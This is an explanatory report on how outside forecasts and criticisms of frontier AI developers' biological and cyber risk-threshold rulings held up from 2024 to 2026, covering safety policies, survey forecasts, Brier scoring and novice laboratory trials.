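# How outside predictions of frontier AI risk-threshold crossings fared, 2024 to 2026

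## What are risk thresholds, who rules on them, and how can an outside prediction be checked?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer describes in advance, in a published safety policy, and that triggers stronger safeguards once one of its models reaches it. The abilities covered could help kill people on a large scale or do enormous economic damage. Examples are helping someone make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had such a policy by the end of 2025 and that nine of them included capability thresholds.

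When a developer has a new model ready, it decides whether the model has reached any of its risk thresholds. It normally publishes this ruling in a system card, the safety report released with the model. Between 2024 and 2026, many outsiders (people and organizations that the developer in question did not employ) made their own judgments. Forecasters put probabilities on future rulings, researchers argued that models already on sale were more dangerous than their makers admitted, and watchdog groups complained that reassuring rulings were based on weak tests. Judging who was right requires knowing the exact wording of the thresholds, who applies them, and what would settle the question.

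### The thresholds and how they changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded a model's risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below. It called its own estimates of where the levels lay "speculative".

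In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four levels to two. High now means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release. Critical means a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and such a model needs safeguards during development. The new version also dropped persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, and replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement as a tracked area.

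For biology, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that lets them "create known biological or chemical threats". Most later disputes are about one of these words. "Counterfactual" assistance is what the model adds to what the same people could do without it, which researchers call uplift. OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model can reach High even if a rival's model already offers the same help. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which includes a biology student but excludes most of the public. "Known" excludes new pathogens, and highly dangerous new ones fall under Critical.

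For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so in either of two ways: by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant ...". (Critical, roughly, is a model that does this to many hardened real-world systems with no human help.)

The word "High" survived the revision, but its meaning moved:

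| Area | High, December 2023 | High, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model lets an expert develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field the help they need to make a CBRN weapon | The model gives novices meaningful help, against a 2021 baseline, with known biological or chemical threats |
| Cyber | The model builds working demonstrations of high-value attacks on hardened targets unaided, or carries out such operations from a detailed plan | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |

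The 2025 cyber threshold looks lower than the 2023 one. OpenAI's 2023 example of a high-value attack was one that takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything, and many operationally useful flaws are less powerful than that. In biology, the 2025 threshold is higher in one respect, since a model that helped an expert invent a weak new agent would have been High in 2023 but would reach neither of the 2025 levels on that ground. So someone who predicted in 2024 that a model would soon be High was using a somewhat different definition from the one OpenAI later applied. Outsiders also lost a way to track models' progress when OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends those levels because they let readers place a model on a scale from 0 to 4 and see its rating rise.

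Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL originally described both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 the term has meant only a set of safeguards. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025 over the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The threshold behind it, CBRN-3, was the ability to "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

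Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists the thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, beside a column of what Anthropic plans to do by itself. The company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may become less safe. It also no longer defines future safety levels by fixed lists of controls, and keeps the ASL labels for existing protections. Two thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and resembles CBRN-3, though the weapon must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and the model must be able to replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised the CB-2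 wording again in May 2026. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicts that some readers will dislike the retreat from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, meaning abilities at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", as quoted by METR. The biological threshold concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind sharpened the definitions in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added a further tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026.

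The companies' biological thresholds share a core test, which *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), a brief from the industry's own association, describes as whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The brief acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer has to judge how much uplift is too much. Two competent people can therefore reach different rulings from the same test scores without either making a mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria borrowed largely from older high-risk industries. The best, Anthropic's, got 34%, and the median was 18%. The study found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether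 a company has kept them. The scores cover only the written policies, and companies' practice may be better or worse.

### How a developer makes a ruling

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the risk threshold. The tests are proxies for real-world risk. For example, OpenAI's biological questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, but answering them well does not show that a model could help a novice do the laboratory work.

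The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group weighs all the evidence and is not bound by the test scores. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or probing by human experts. Its finding is a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI then publishes its results and reasoning, with any redactions it thinks necessary.

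Anthropic's process is shorter. Its own experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose the same risk.

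Outsiders cannot overrule OpenAI or Anthropic on whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI will bring in third-party testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available, and its advisory group may ask for independent opinions. Anthropic's written policy goes further. It lets external reviewers publish their disagreements, and it requires the company to commission a review when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own policies, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but developers still do the assessments themselves, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI (2026) handles such legal duties in a separate document and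 keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

An outsider who predicts that a developer will declare a crossing is therefore predicting both what the model can do and what the company will be willing to say about it.

### Precautionary rulings

A developer sometimes makes a precautionary ruling, treating a model as above a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It cited preliminary tests and expert assessments, tightened security, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. It did not claim that Astra had carried out the kind of attack that defines the Critical level.

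Switching on safeguards before a crossing is proven is sensible, since waiting for proof of a catastrophic ability is a poor plan. But the decision is weaker evidence that the model has crossed the threshold than proof would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer switches on safeguards whenever it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that a model has crossed, and that its estimate in those cases is typically 40%. If its estimates are sound, about six in ten of the models that get safeguards this way have not crossed the threshold.

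As models improve, they start to score near the top of every test the developer has, and the tests can then no longer show that a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem, finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its AI research threshold. A ruling made in these conditions may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities. It could also understate those abilities, because a company that privately believes its model has crossed a threshold may prefer to publish that it cannot rule out a crossing.

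This distinction affects how outside predictions are scored. If a forecaster predicted that the developer would switch on its High safeguards by December, and it did so as a precaution in November, the forecaster was right. The same event gives some support to a biologist's claim that the model actually helps novices make weapons, but doesn't confirm it.

### Three kinds of outside claim

A *forecast* is a claim that a model will cross a threshold, made before the model exists or before anyone has assessed it. Ideally, it includes a date by which the crossing will happen and a probability. Forecasts are the easiest claims to check, provided that the forecaster named the threshold and said what would count as crossing it.

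A *crossing claim* is an outsider's claim that an existing model has already crossed a risk threshold, usually against the developer's ruling. This is the hardest kind of claim to support because it requires evidence of what the people named in the threshold can do with the model. A high score on a virology exam is relevant, but the biological High threshold concerns whether a novice could use the model to make a biological threat.

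An *evidence challenge* claims only that the published evidence does not support the developer's ruling that a model is below a threshold. For example, the developer may not have compared the model with unaided humans, or its testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. The critic does not claim that the model crossed the threshold, so the challenge can be right even if the model was below it. How much evidence a critic can fairly demand depends on the developer's policy. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the advisory group may conclude that a model is below a threshold if its results on automated tests stay under the indicative scores. A gap in the tests therefore breached Anthropic's own standard but did not necessarily breach OpenAI's.

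Outsiders switch between these claims, often within a paragraph, and a critic who begins with "they have not shown it is safe" may end with "it is dangerous". It is fair to judge people by what they wrote and to give credit in proportion to the foresight it took. A well-founded evidence challenge is good criticism, but it takes less foresight than a correct forecast because the critic only has to read the system card carefully.

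### Three checks and four verdicts

*Later developer rulings* are the most direct check, because only the developer can make a ruling. They are also the most problematic, because the company judges its own models, can reword the threshold between the prediction and the ruling, and may make the ruling as a precaution. If the wording has changed, the fair test is the wording in force when the prediction was made.

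*Third-party findings* are test results or studies by someone other than the developer. A government institute might run a model against simulated networks, or a university might give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then compare their laboratory work. These findings are valuable because they are independent. But the Frontier Model Forum is right that a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and trials with people take so long that the model tested is often out of date when the results appear.

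*Later model generations* give circumstantial evidence. If a successor that is only slightly better on most tests clearly crosses a threshold, its predecessor was probably close. If several more generations arrive and independent testers still find little, the early prediction of a crossing looks wrong. Neither pattern proves when the threshold was crossed, since an ability can appear quite suddenly between one model and the next. An old model can also turn out to be stronger than its maker thought. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more ability in the same model.

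Where the checks disagree, most weight should go to the one closest to the model and the threshold that the outsider named.

The following invented cases illustrate the four verdicts. In each, a developer called Alder has one biological threshold worded like OpenAI's High.

A claim *held up* if the checks confirm what it asserted. A virologist might forecast in January that Alder 3, due in the spring, will reach the threshold. That forecast holds up if Alder rules in May that the model has reached it and publishes a trial in which novices with the model completed the key laboratory steps far more often than novices without it. An evidence challenge is judged on whether the evidence was lacking, so if a watchdog objects that Alder 2's system card contains no human comparison, and Alder agrees and runs one, the objection holds up even if the comparison shows that Alder 2 gave novices no help.

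*Right but early* applies when the predicted event happened, but later than the outsider said or with a later model. For example, on 1 March 2025 a forecaster says that Alder will declare a crossing by the end of June, and Alder declares one on 10 September. The lead time, meaning the days between the prediction and the ruling that confirmed it, is 193 days, and the forecast missed its deadline by 72. The verdict needs a limit, because anyone who predicts a crossing with every new model will eventually be right. The outsider deserves less credit as the delay grows and as more models are released in between.

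*Not borne out* means that a claim was tested in a way that could have supported it, and the results went against it. For example, suppose a campaign group announces that Alder 3 already helps novices make weapons. A university then obtains the model with its safeguards off, runs a large trial and finds no difference between novices with and without it. Alder 4 and Alder 5 do little better in the same trial. The verdict would not apply if nobody had tested the models, because a lack of testing is not evidence against the claim.

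Some claims cannot be settled. Suppose a chemist says that Alder 2 has crossed a risk threshold, and Alder disagrees. The company withdraws the model before anyone outside can run a trial, rewords the threshold, and then rules Alder 3 above the new one as a precaution. The chemist may have been right, but Alder 2 can no longer be tested, and the later ruling concerns a different model and a different threshold.

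## How accurate were forecasters who gave probabilities?

Much of the evidence on numerical forecasts comes from one survey, AI 2025, which asked people what would happen in AI during 2025. AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran it with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The survey opened on 30 November 2024, closed on 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Every question was optional. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so only some respondents knew about it when they answered.

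### Who answered, and what the survey asked

The organisers found respondents through X, their newsletter and their own networks. According to the final write-up by the organisers and the research group Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. The respondents were far from a random sample, even of AI researchers, and any bias would probably be towards predicting too many dangerous crossings.

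Four questions each asked whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, a model with a higher "pre-mitigation" risk score (the grade before safeguards) under its 2023 framework than o1-preview. That was the company's leading reasoning model when the organisers wrote the questions. The forecasts below are medians.

| Would OpenAI report... | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at Medium or higher | 60% | Yes (Deep Research) |
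| CBRN at High or higher | 30% | Yes, though the organisers first called it ambiguous |
| Model autonomy at Medium or higher | 65% | Yes (o3-mini) |
| Persuasion at High or higher | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The cyber and autonomy questions resolved before OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. They were less important because a move from Low to Medium added no new barrier to a release. Of the three questions that resolved, only the CBRN one was about the kind of capability threshold crossing that matters here, and it was the only one on which the median forecaster gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

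Epoch AI lists o1-preview's starting levels as Low for cyber and Medium for CBRN, while Binksmith and colleagues list them the other way round. The forecasting questions support Epoch AI's version. The cyber question was whether a later model would exceed o1-preview by reaching Medium, which would make no sense if o1-preview were already at Medium. Binksmith and colleagues' version would also require a later model to rise two levels in CBRN to count. Their May 2025 update most likely swapped the two ratings.

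### How the CBRN answer changed

In that May update, the organisers said the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked biological and chemical ability differently, and OpenAI had just rated its newest models, o3 and o4-mini, below the new High threshold. Two months later, OpenAI rated another model, ChatGPT Agent, High for biological risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). By the final write-up, the question counted as a yes.

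Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who had also entered the survey, was in charge of resolutions and of choosing the scoring method. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard because of that role.

Whether "yes" is correct depends on how strictly one reads the question. Read literally, the question was about a pre-mitigation CBRN score, which OpenAI no longer issued, and the new category left out nuclear and radiological weapons. But the half of the 2023 definition about people with basic training is very close to the 2025 High threshold, so a model that OpenAI places above the new threshold would almost certainly have been above the old one too.

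Yes seems the better answer, since the question was about what OpenAI would report and OpenAI reported High. Epoch AI's write-up also concludes that the forecasters were wrong about the models themselves, because GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" of giving non-experts meaningful help. OpenAI's rulings don't establish that. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, a statement quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post by an independent forecaster. The respondents were wrong about the ruling, but there is much less evidence on whether they were also wrong about the models' abilities.

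In their written reasons, many forecasters argued that models would struggle to develop novel threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct. But they gave too little weight to the easier half of the definition, which required no novelty. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher level, though Epoch AI points out that this belief should have lowered the cyber and autonomy forecasts too.

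### Scoring the risk-level forecasts

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no) and square it, then average the results. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts give:

- cyber: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- CBRN: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

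These forecasters' score depends heavily on how the CBRN question is resolved. With all three questions, the score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. If the CBRN question had stayed ambiguous and been left out, the score would have been (0.16 + 0.1225) / 2 = 0.14, which is respectable. If a strict judge had resolved it as a no because OpenAI never published a CBRN score of High, the score would have been 0.12.

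These numbers are weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, things to which she gives 30% happen 30% of the time. Even so, if she gave 60%, 30% and 65% on these questions, she should expect a Brier score of about 0.23, because uncertain forecasts add to the score (higher is worse) even when the uncertainty is justified. The actual score of 0.26 is hardly different. If the questions were independent, the chance of three yeses on her probabilities would be 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%. But they all concern one company and largely the same models, so their outcomes tend to move together, which makes three yeses less surprising than 12% suggests.

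All three questions resolved yes. The group, which one would expect to lean towards alarm, gave the most consequential outcome less than a one-in-three chance within a year of its happening. This is some evidence against the idea that people worried about AI systematically predict crossings too early. The survey did not ask about the Critical level or Anthropic's thresholds, so it provides no evidence about how well such people would predict those.

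### Why forecasters underestimated Cybench

The survey also asked about five benchmarks, and the median forecast was accurate on most of them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from hacking competitions, where the median forecast for the best score was 62% and the actual best score was 82%.

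Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a strong result on a hacking benchmark would suggest a dangerous model and invite scrutiny. Anthropic published the winning score itself, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had managed to set up.

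The survey materials also mistakenly gave the best existing score as 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organisers didn't know. Adding those ten points to the median forecast would bring it to 72%, still ten points too low, so the error might explain at most half of the miss. Respondents were overconfident too. They gave 130 usable ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 70% of those ranges did.

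Decisions about whether a model has crossed a cyber risk threshold depend partly on tests like Cybench. Someone relying on the median Cybench forecast in December 2024 would have expected noticeably weaker hacking models at the end of 2025 than the companies actually had. But solving competition problems is very different from attacking a defended network, and OpenAI's framework doesn't define any threshold by a Cybench score.

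People who expected transformative AI soon did not do better overall. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly below the rest, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.39). But AI Futures Project staff did well, with Jonas Vollmer 10th of 413 on the leaderboard and Thomas Larsen 16th. The group reports that its staff's lead over other forecasters was largest on Cybench and on public concern about AI.

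### Ajeya Cotra's own scoring

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too pessimistic about revenue. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, when it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects that the survey's starting figure was too low, which would make her error smaller. She says she "did fine" on OpenAI's risk levels.

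Cotra's scoring of her own forecasts is rare and useful, and to her credit she dwells on the revenue question, which she says she "completely bombed". Her third place on the leaderboard shows that she was a good general forecaster of AI in 2025, but the ranking combines all answers, and most of her score comes from questions other than the three on risk levels. In the same post she made new predictions for 2026, none of them about a developer's ruling. The closest are a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research at the leading company by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. Neither can be scored until the year is over.

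### Questions on forecasting platforms

The survey's risk-level questions also ran on Metaculus, a website where people post and update probabilities, but very few people took part. The cyber question drew eight forecasters there and the autonomy question drew six, and both questions resolved yes.

Metaculus' CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), stood at 40% in July 2025, with nine forecasters. Some time after GPT-5 came out in August, Forecasting AI Futures quoted 65% for a question with the same wording. In July 2026, more than six months after the deadline, Metaculus still showed no resolution and a probability of 10%. OpenAI's ruling on ChatGPT Agent had been public for about a year by then, so the 10% presumably reflected a guess about how strictly Metaculus would read "pre-mitigation" and "CBRN", rather than doubt about what OpenAI had announced.

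A question about Anthropic had the same problem. Forecasting AI Futures also quoted a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce, before the end of 2025, that one of its systems "is ASL-3". Anthropic had already switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, but as a precaution, without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold, and the label no longer described models. A forecaster who knew every relevant fact could still reasonably say 37%. Unless a question like this says how a precautionary ruling counts, the probabilities people give are poor evidence for or against their foresight.

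The blog post also gives a median date of late 2025 for models that can help novices acquire and use known biological weapons, a level it equates with OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3. Its author was writing after both companies had introduced the stronger safeguards, and thought that models were "not quite there yet" but probably no more than a few months away. The rulings can't be used to grade this forecast, because it is about ability and its author read both rulings as cautious.

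Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) asked for dates instead of probabilities. It opened on 1 July 2025, and its only forecaster gave April 2026 for High in biology, about nine months after OpenAI's actual ruling that July. On the companion question about cyber, one forecaster gave 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. OpenAI announced the first High ruling in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card on 5 February 2026, 74 days before the forecast date, and named the first Critical model in its post *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, nearly eight months before the forecast date. All three forecasts were too late, which is consistent with the survey, but one forecaster per question is weak evidence.

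AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed to entries in January. Its announced subjects are benchmark scores, revenue, "uplift" and public opinion. Its results will not be known until the year ends.

### When biology experts expected models to match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's predictions, asked a more specialised group about biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both laboratory work and biosecurity, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

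Each participant estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under thirteen scenarios, each with AI models having gained a particular ability, and said when they expected models to gain that ability. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% initially and 1.5% in that scenario.

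Most participants expected a model to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them in April 2025. That was within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most participants had expected. The institute thinks models can probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats, a second ability from the list.

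The date forecast was a much worse miss than anything in the AI 2025 survey, even though the experts who made it knew far more biology. By their own estimates, they should now have thought an epidemic about five times as likely, at 1.5% rather than 0.3%. Unlike the date, those risk figures can't be checked properly, because a single year without an epidemic is the expected result at either probability.

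The lesson for threshold rulings depends on what a score on this test means for a novice in a laboratory, and forecasters have since erred in the opposite direction on that question. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, approached the institute about a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting the laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

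| | Internet only | Internet plus AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in the first group and about four in the second. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the models, but it is enough to refute the median forecast, which implied about 21 successes in the AI group.

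Respondents in these two studies underestimated how soon models would reach expert test scores, expecting it to take years when o3 did it within months. They also overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory, expecting success rates to more than double when the trial found no benefit. Developers base their rulings largely on written tests and on being unable to rule out risk. Rulings will therefore probably come sooner than the biologists' timelines suggest, and a ruling is only limited evidence that novices are getting much practical help.

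In the laboratory study, the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists were the least accurate. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues found that the ordering was stable when they resampled the data, but they declined to conclude from one trial that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of biology.

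After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most respondents lowered their forecasts of how often novices with AI help would succeed, and the new median forecasts were 7% in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

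## Were critics right that biological thresholds were close in 2024 and 2025?

The surveyed forecasters gave numerical predictions of future events, whereas most outside criticism about biology concerned models already on sale. Critics read a model's system card and argued that the developer had no good grounds for ruling it below the threshold, or that it was more dangerous than the ruling implied. In September 2024 OpenAI was saying that its models could not help novices make biological weapons. By July 2025 it was treating one of its models as though it could, and Anthropic had done the same with one of its own in May 2025. Most of the critics had not predicted that a crossing was coming, although this sequence makes them look as if they had.

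### Could o1-preview coach a novice?

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and rated it Medium for CBRN risk, one level above its predecessor GPT-4o. The *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the model gave experts useful help in planning how to reproduce a known biological threat, which matched the 2023 definition of Medium. OpenAI concluded that non-experts would not get far because making such a weapon "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". That claim mattered because a High rating would have delayed the release until extra safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

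*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an autumn 2024 post by Luca Righetti, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the evidence that OpenAI's model was below the biological threshold. OpenAI was developing a hands-on test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model without waiting for the results and relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work, and whether the model clearly failed it. A test supports a ruling that the model is below the threshold only if both answers are yes, since a model that fails the easier task will presumably fail the harder one too. A good score leaves the question open, and so does a bad score on a test that is harder than coaching a novice.

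| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | 74.5% (81% for the final version) | About 79%, with the internet |
| Gryphon questions | Recall practical details that people outside the field would not know | 69.1% | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios | Work out the result of a multi-step DNA experiment | 39.4% | About 60%, with specialist software |

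On ProtocolQA, the final version of the model did about as well as experts with Google, a comparison that OpenAI left out of the system card. The model scored 69% on the questions OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, but outsiders could not tell whether that was good or bad. Righetti suspected that it might already be expert level, because hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions and even a specialist may score well below 100%. o1-preview clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios. But that test was designed to measure help for professional biologists, and some weapons require no cloning, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice. Righetti also thought the set-up held the model back, because it had to answer each question in one go and without the DNA software that human experts use. He acknowledged that the US AI Safety Institute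 had since given models such software and seen no clear effect on this test.

He ended by saying that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for him to check its work, which other companies had not done.

He pointed out that OpenAI had the model answer each question 32 times and counted the consensus answer, whereas the human figures are averages over individuals, so the comparison on ProtocolQA slightly favors the model. He also found it odd that four of the five results on Cloning Scenarios were exactly 39.4%, but ties are not very surprising because OpenAI used 33 of the questions, and 39.4% is 13 right out of 33. In a comment under the post, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, raised a more basic problem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet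 had similar scores on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), yet GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench (17% against 7.1%). If two tests of supposedly the same skill give such different results, neither an alarming score nor a reassuring one is strong evidence about a model's ability.

Righetti could have put more weight on one result in the system card. OpenAI asked biology experts to compare o1-preview's answers to long questions about biological threats with answers that other experts had written using the internet. They judged the model's instructions easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. Nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory, but this was the closest evidence in the card about hands-on help, and it weighed against OpenAI's conclusion.

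OpenAI later supplied much of what Righetti had found missing. By April 2025 it had published human scores for the Gryphon questions, with 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' consensus. o1-preview had scored 69%, higher than at least four in five individual experts, so Righetti's suspicion was reasonable. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, also beat them, with 66.7%. OpenAI also rewrote ProtocolQA so that the model had to write its own answers, and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%. Nearly every version of o3, a much stronger model, scored lower than that, so o1-preview very probably would have too.

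Righetti's challenge to the evidence held up, but OpenAI's Medium rating for o1-preview was probably still correct, because the novice laboratory trial described earlier used much stronger models and found no benefit from them. Righetti wrote eight or nine months before OpenAI first ruled a model High in biology, but he made no prediction, so the gap doesn't count as lead time. OpenAI kept to the Medium rating in the months after his post, and its *o3-mini System Card* (2025) gave the same rating for CBRN.

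### What the virology test showed about o3

The Virology Capabilities Test was meant to measure practical knowledge better than the tests Righetti had criticised. SecureBio wrote it with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (2025), that a typical question describes growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell for a certain time, after which something goes wrong, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely problem. Many questions include images. The researchers consulted virologists, aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching the web, and left out explicitly hazardous material. eWeek gives 322 questions, OpenAI used 350 from SecureBio, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279, of which 172 need images. These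 are presumably different versions of the test, so scores from different documents are only roughly comparable.

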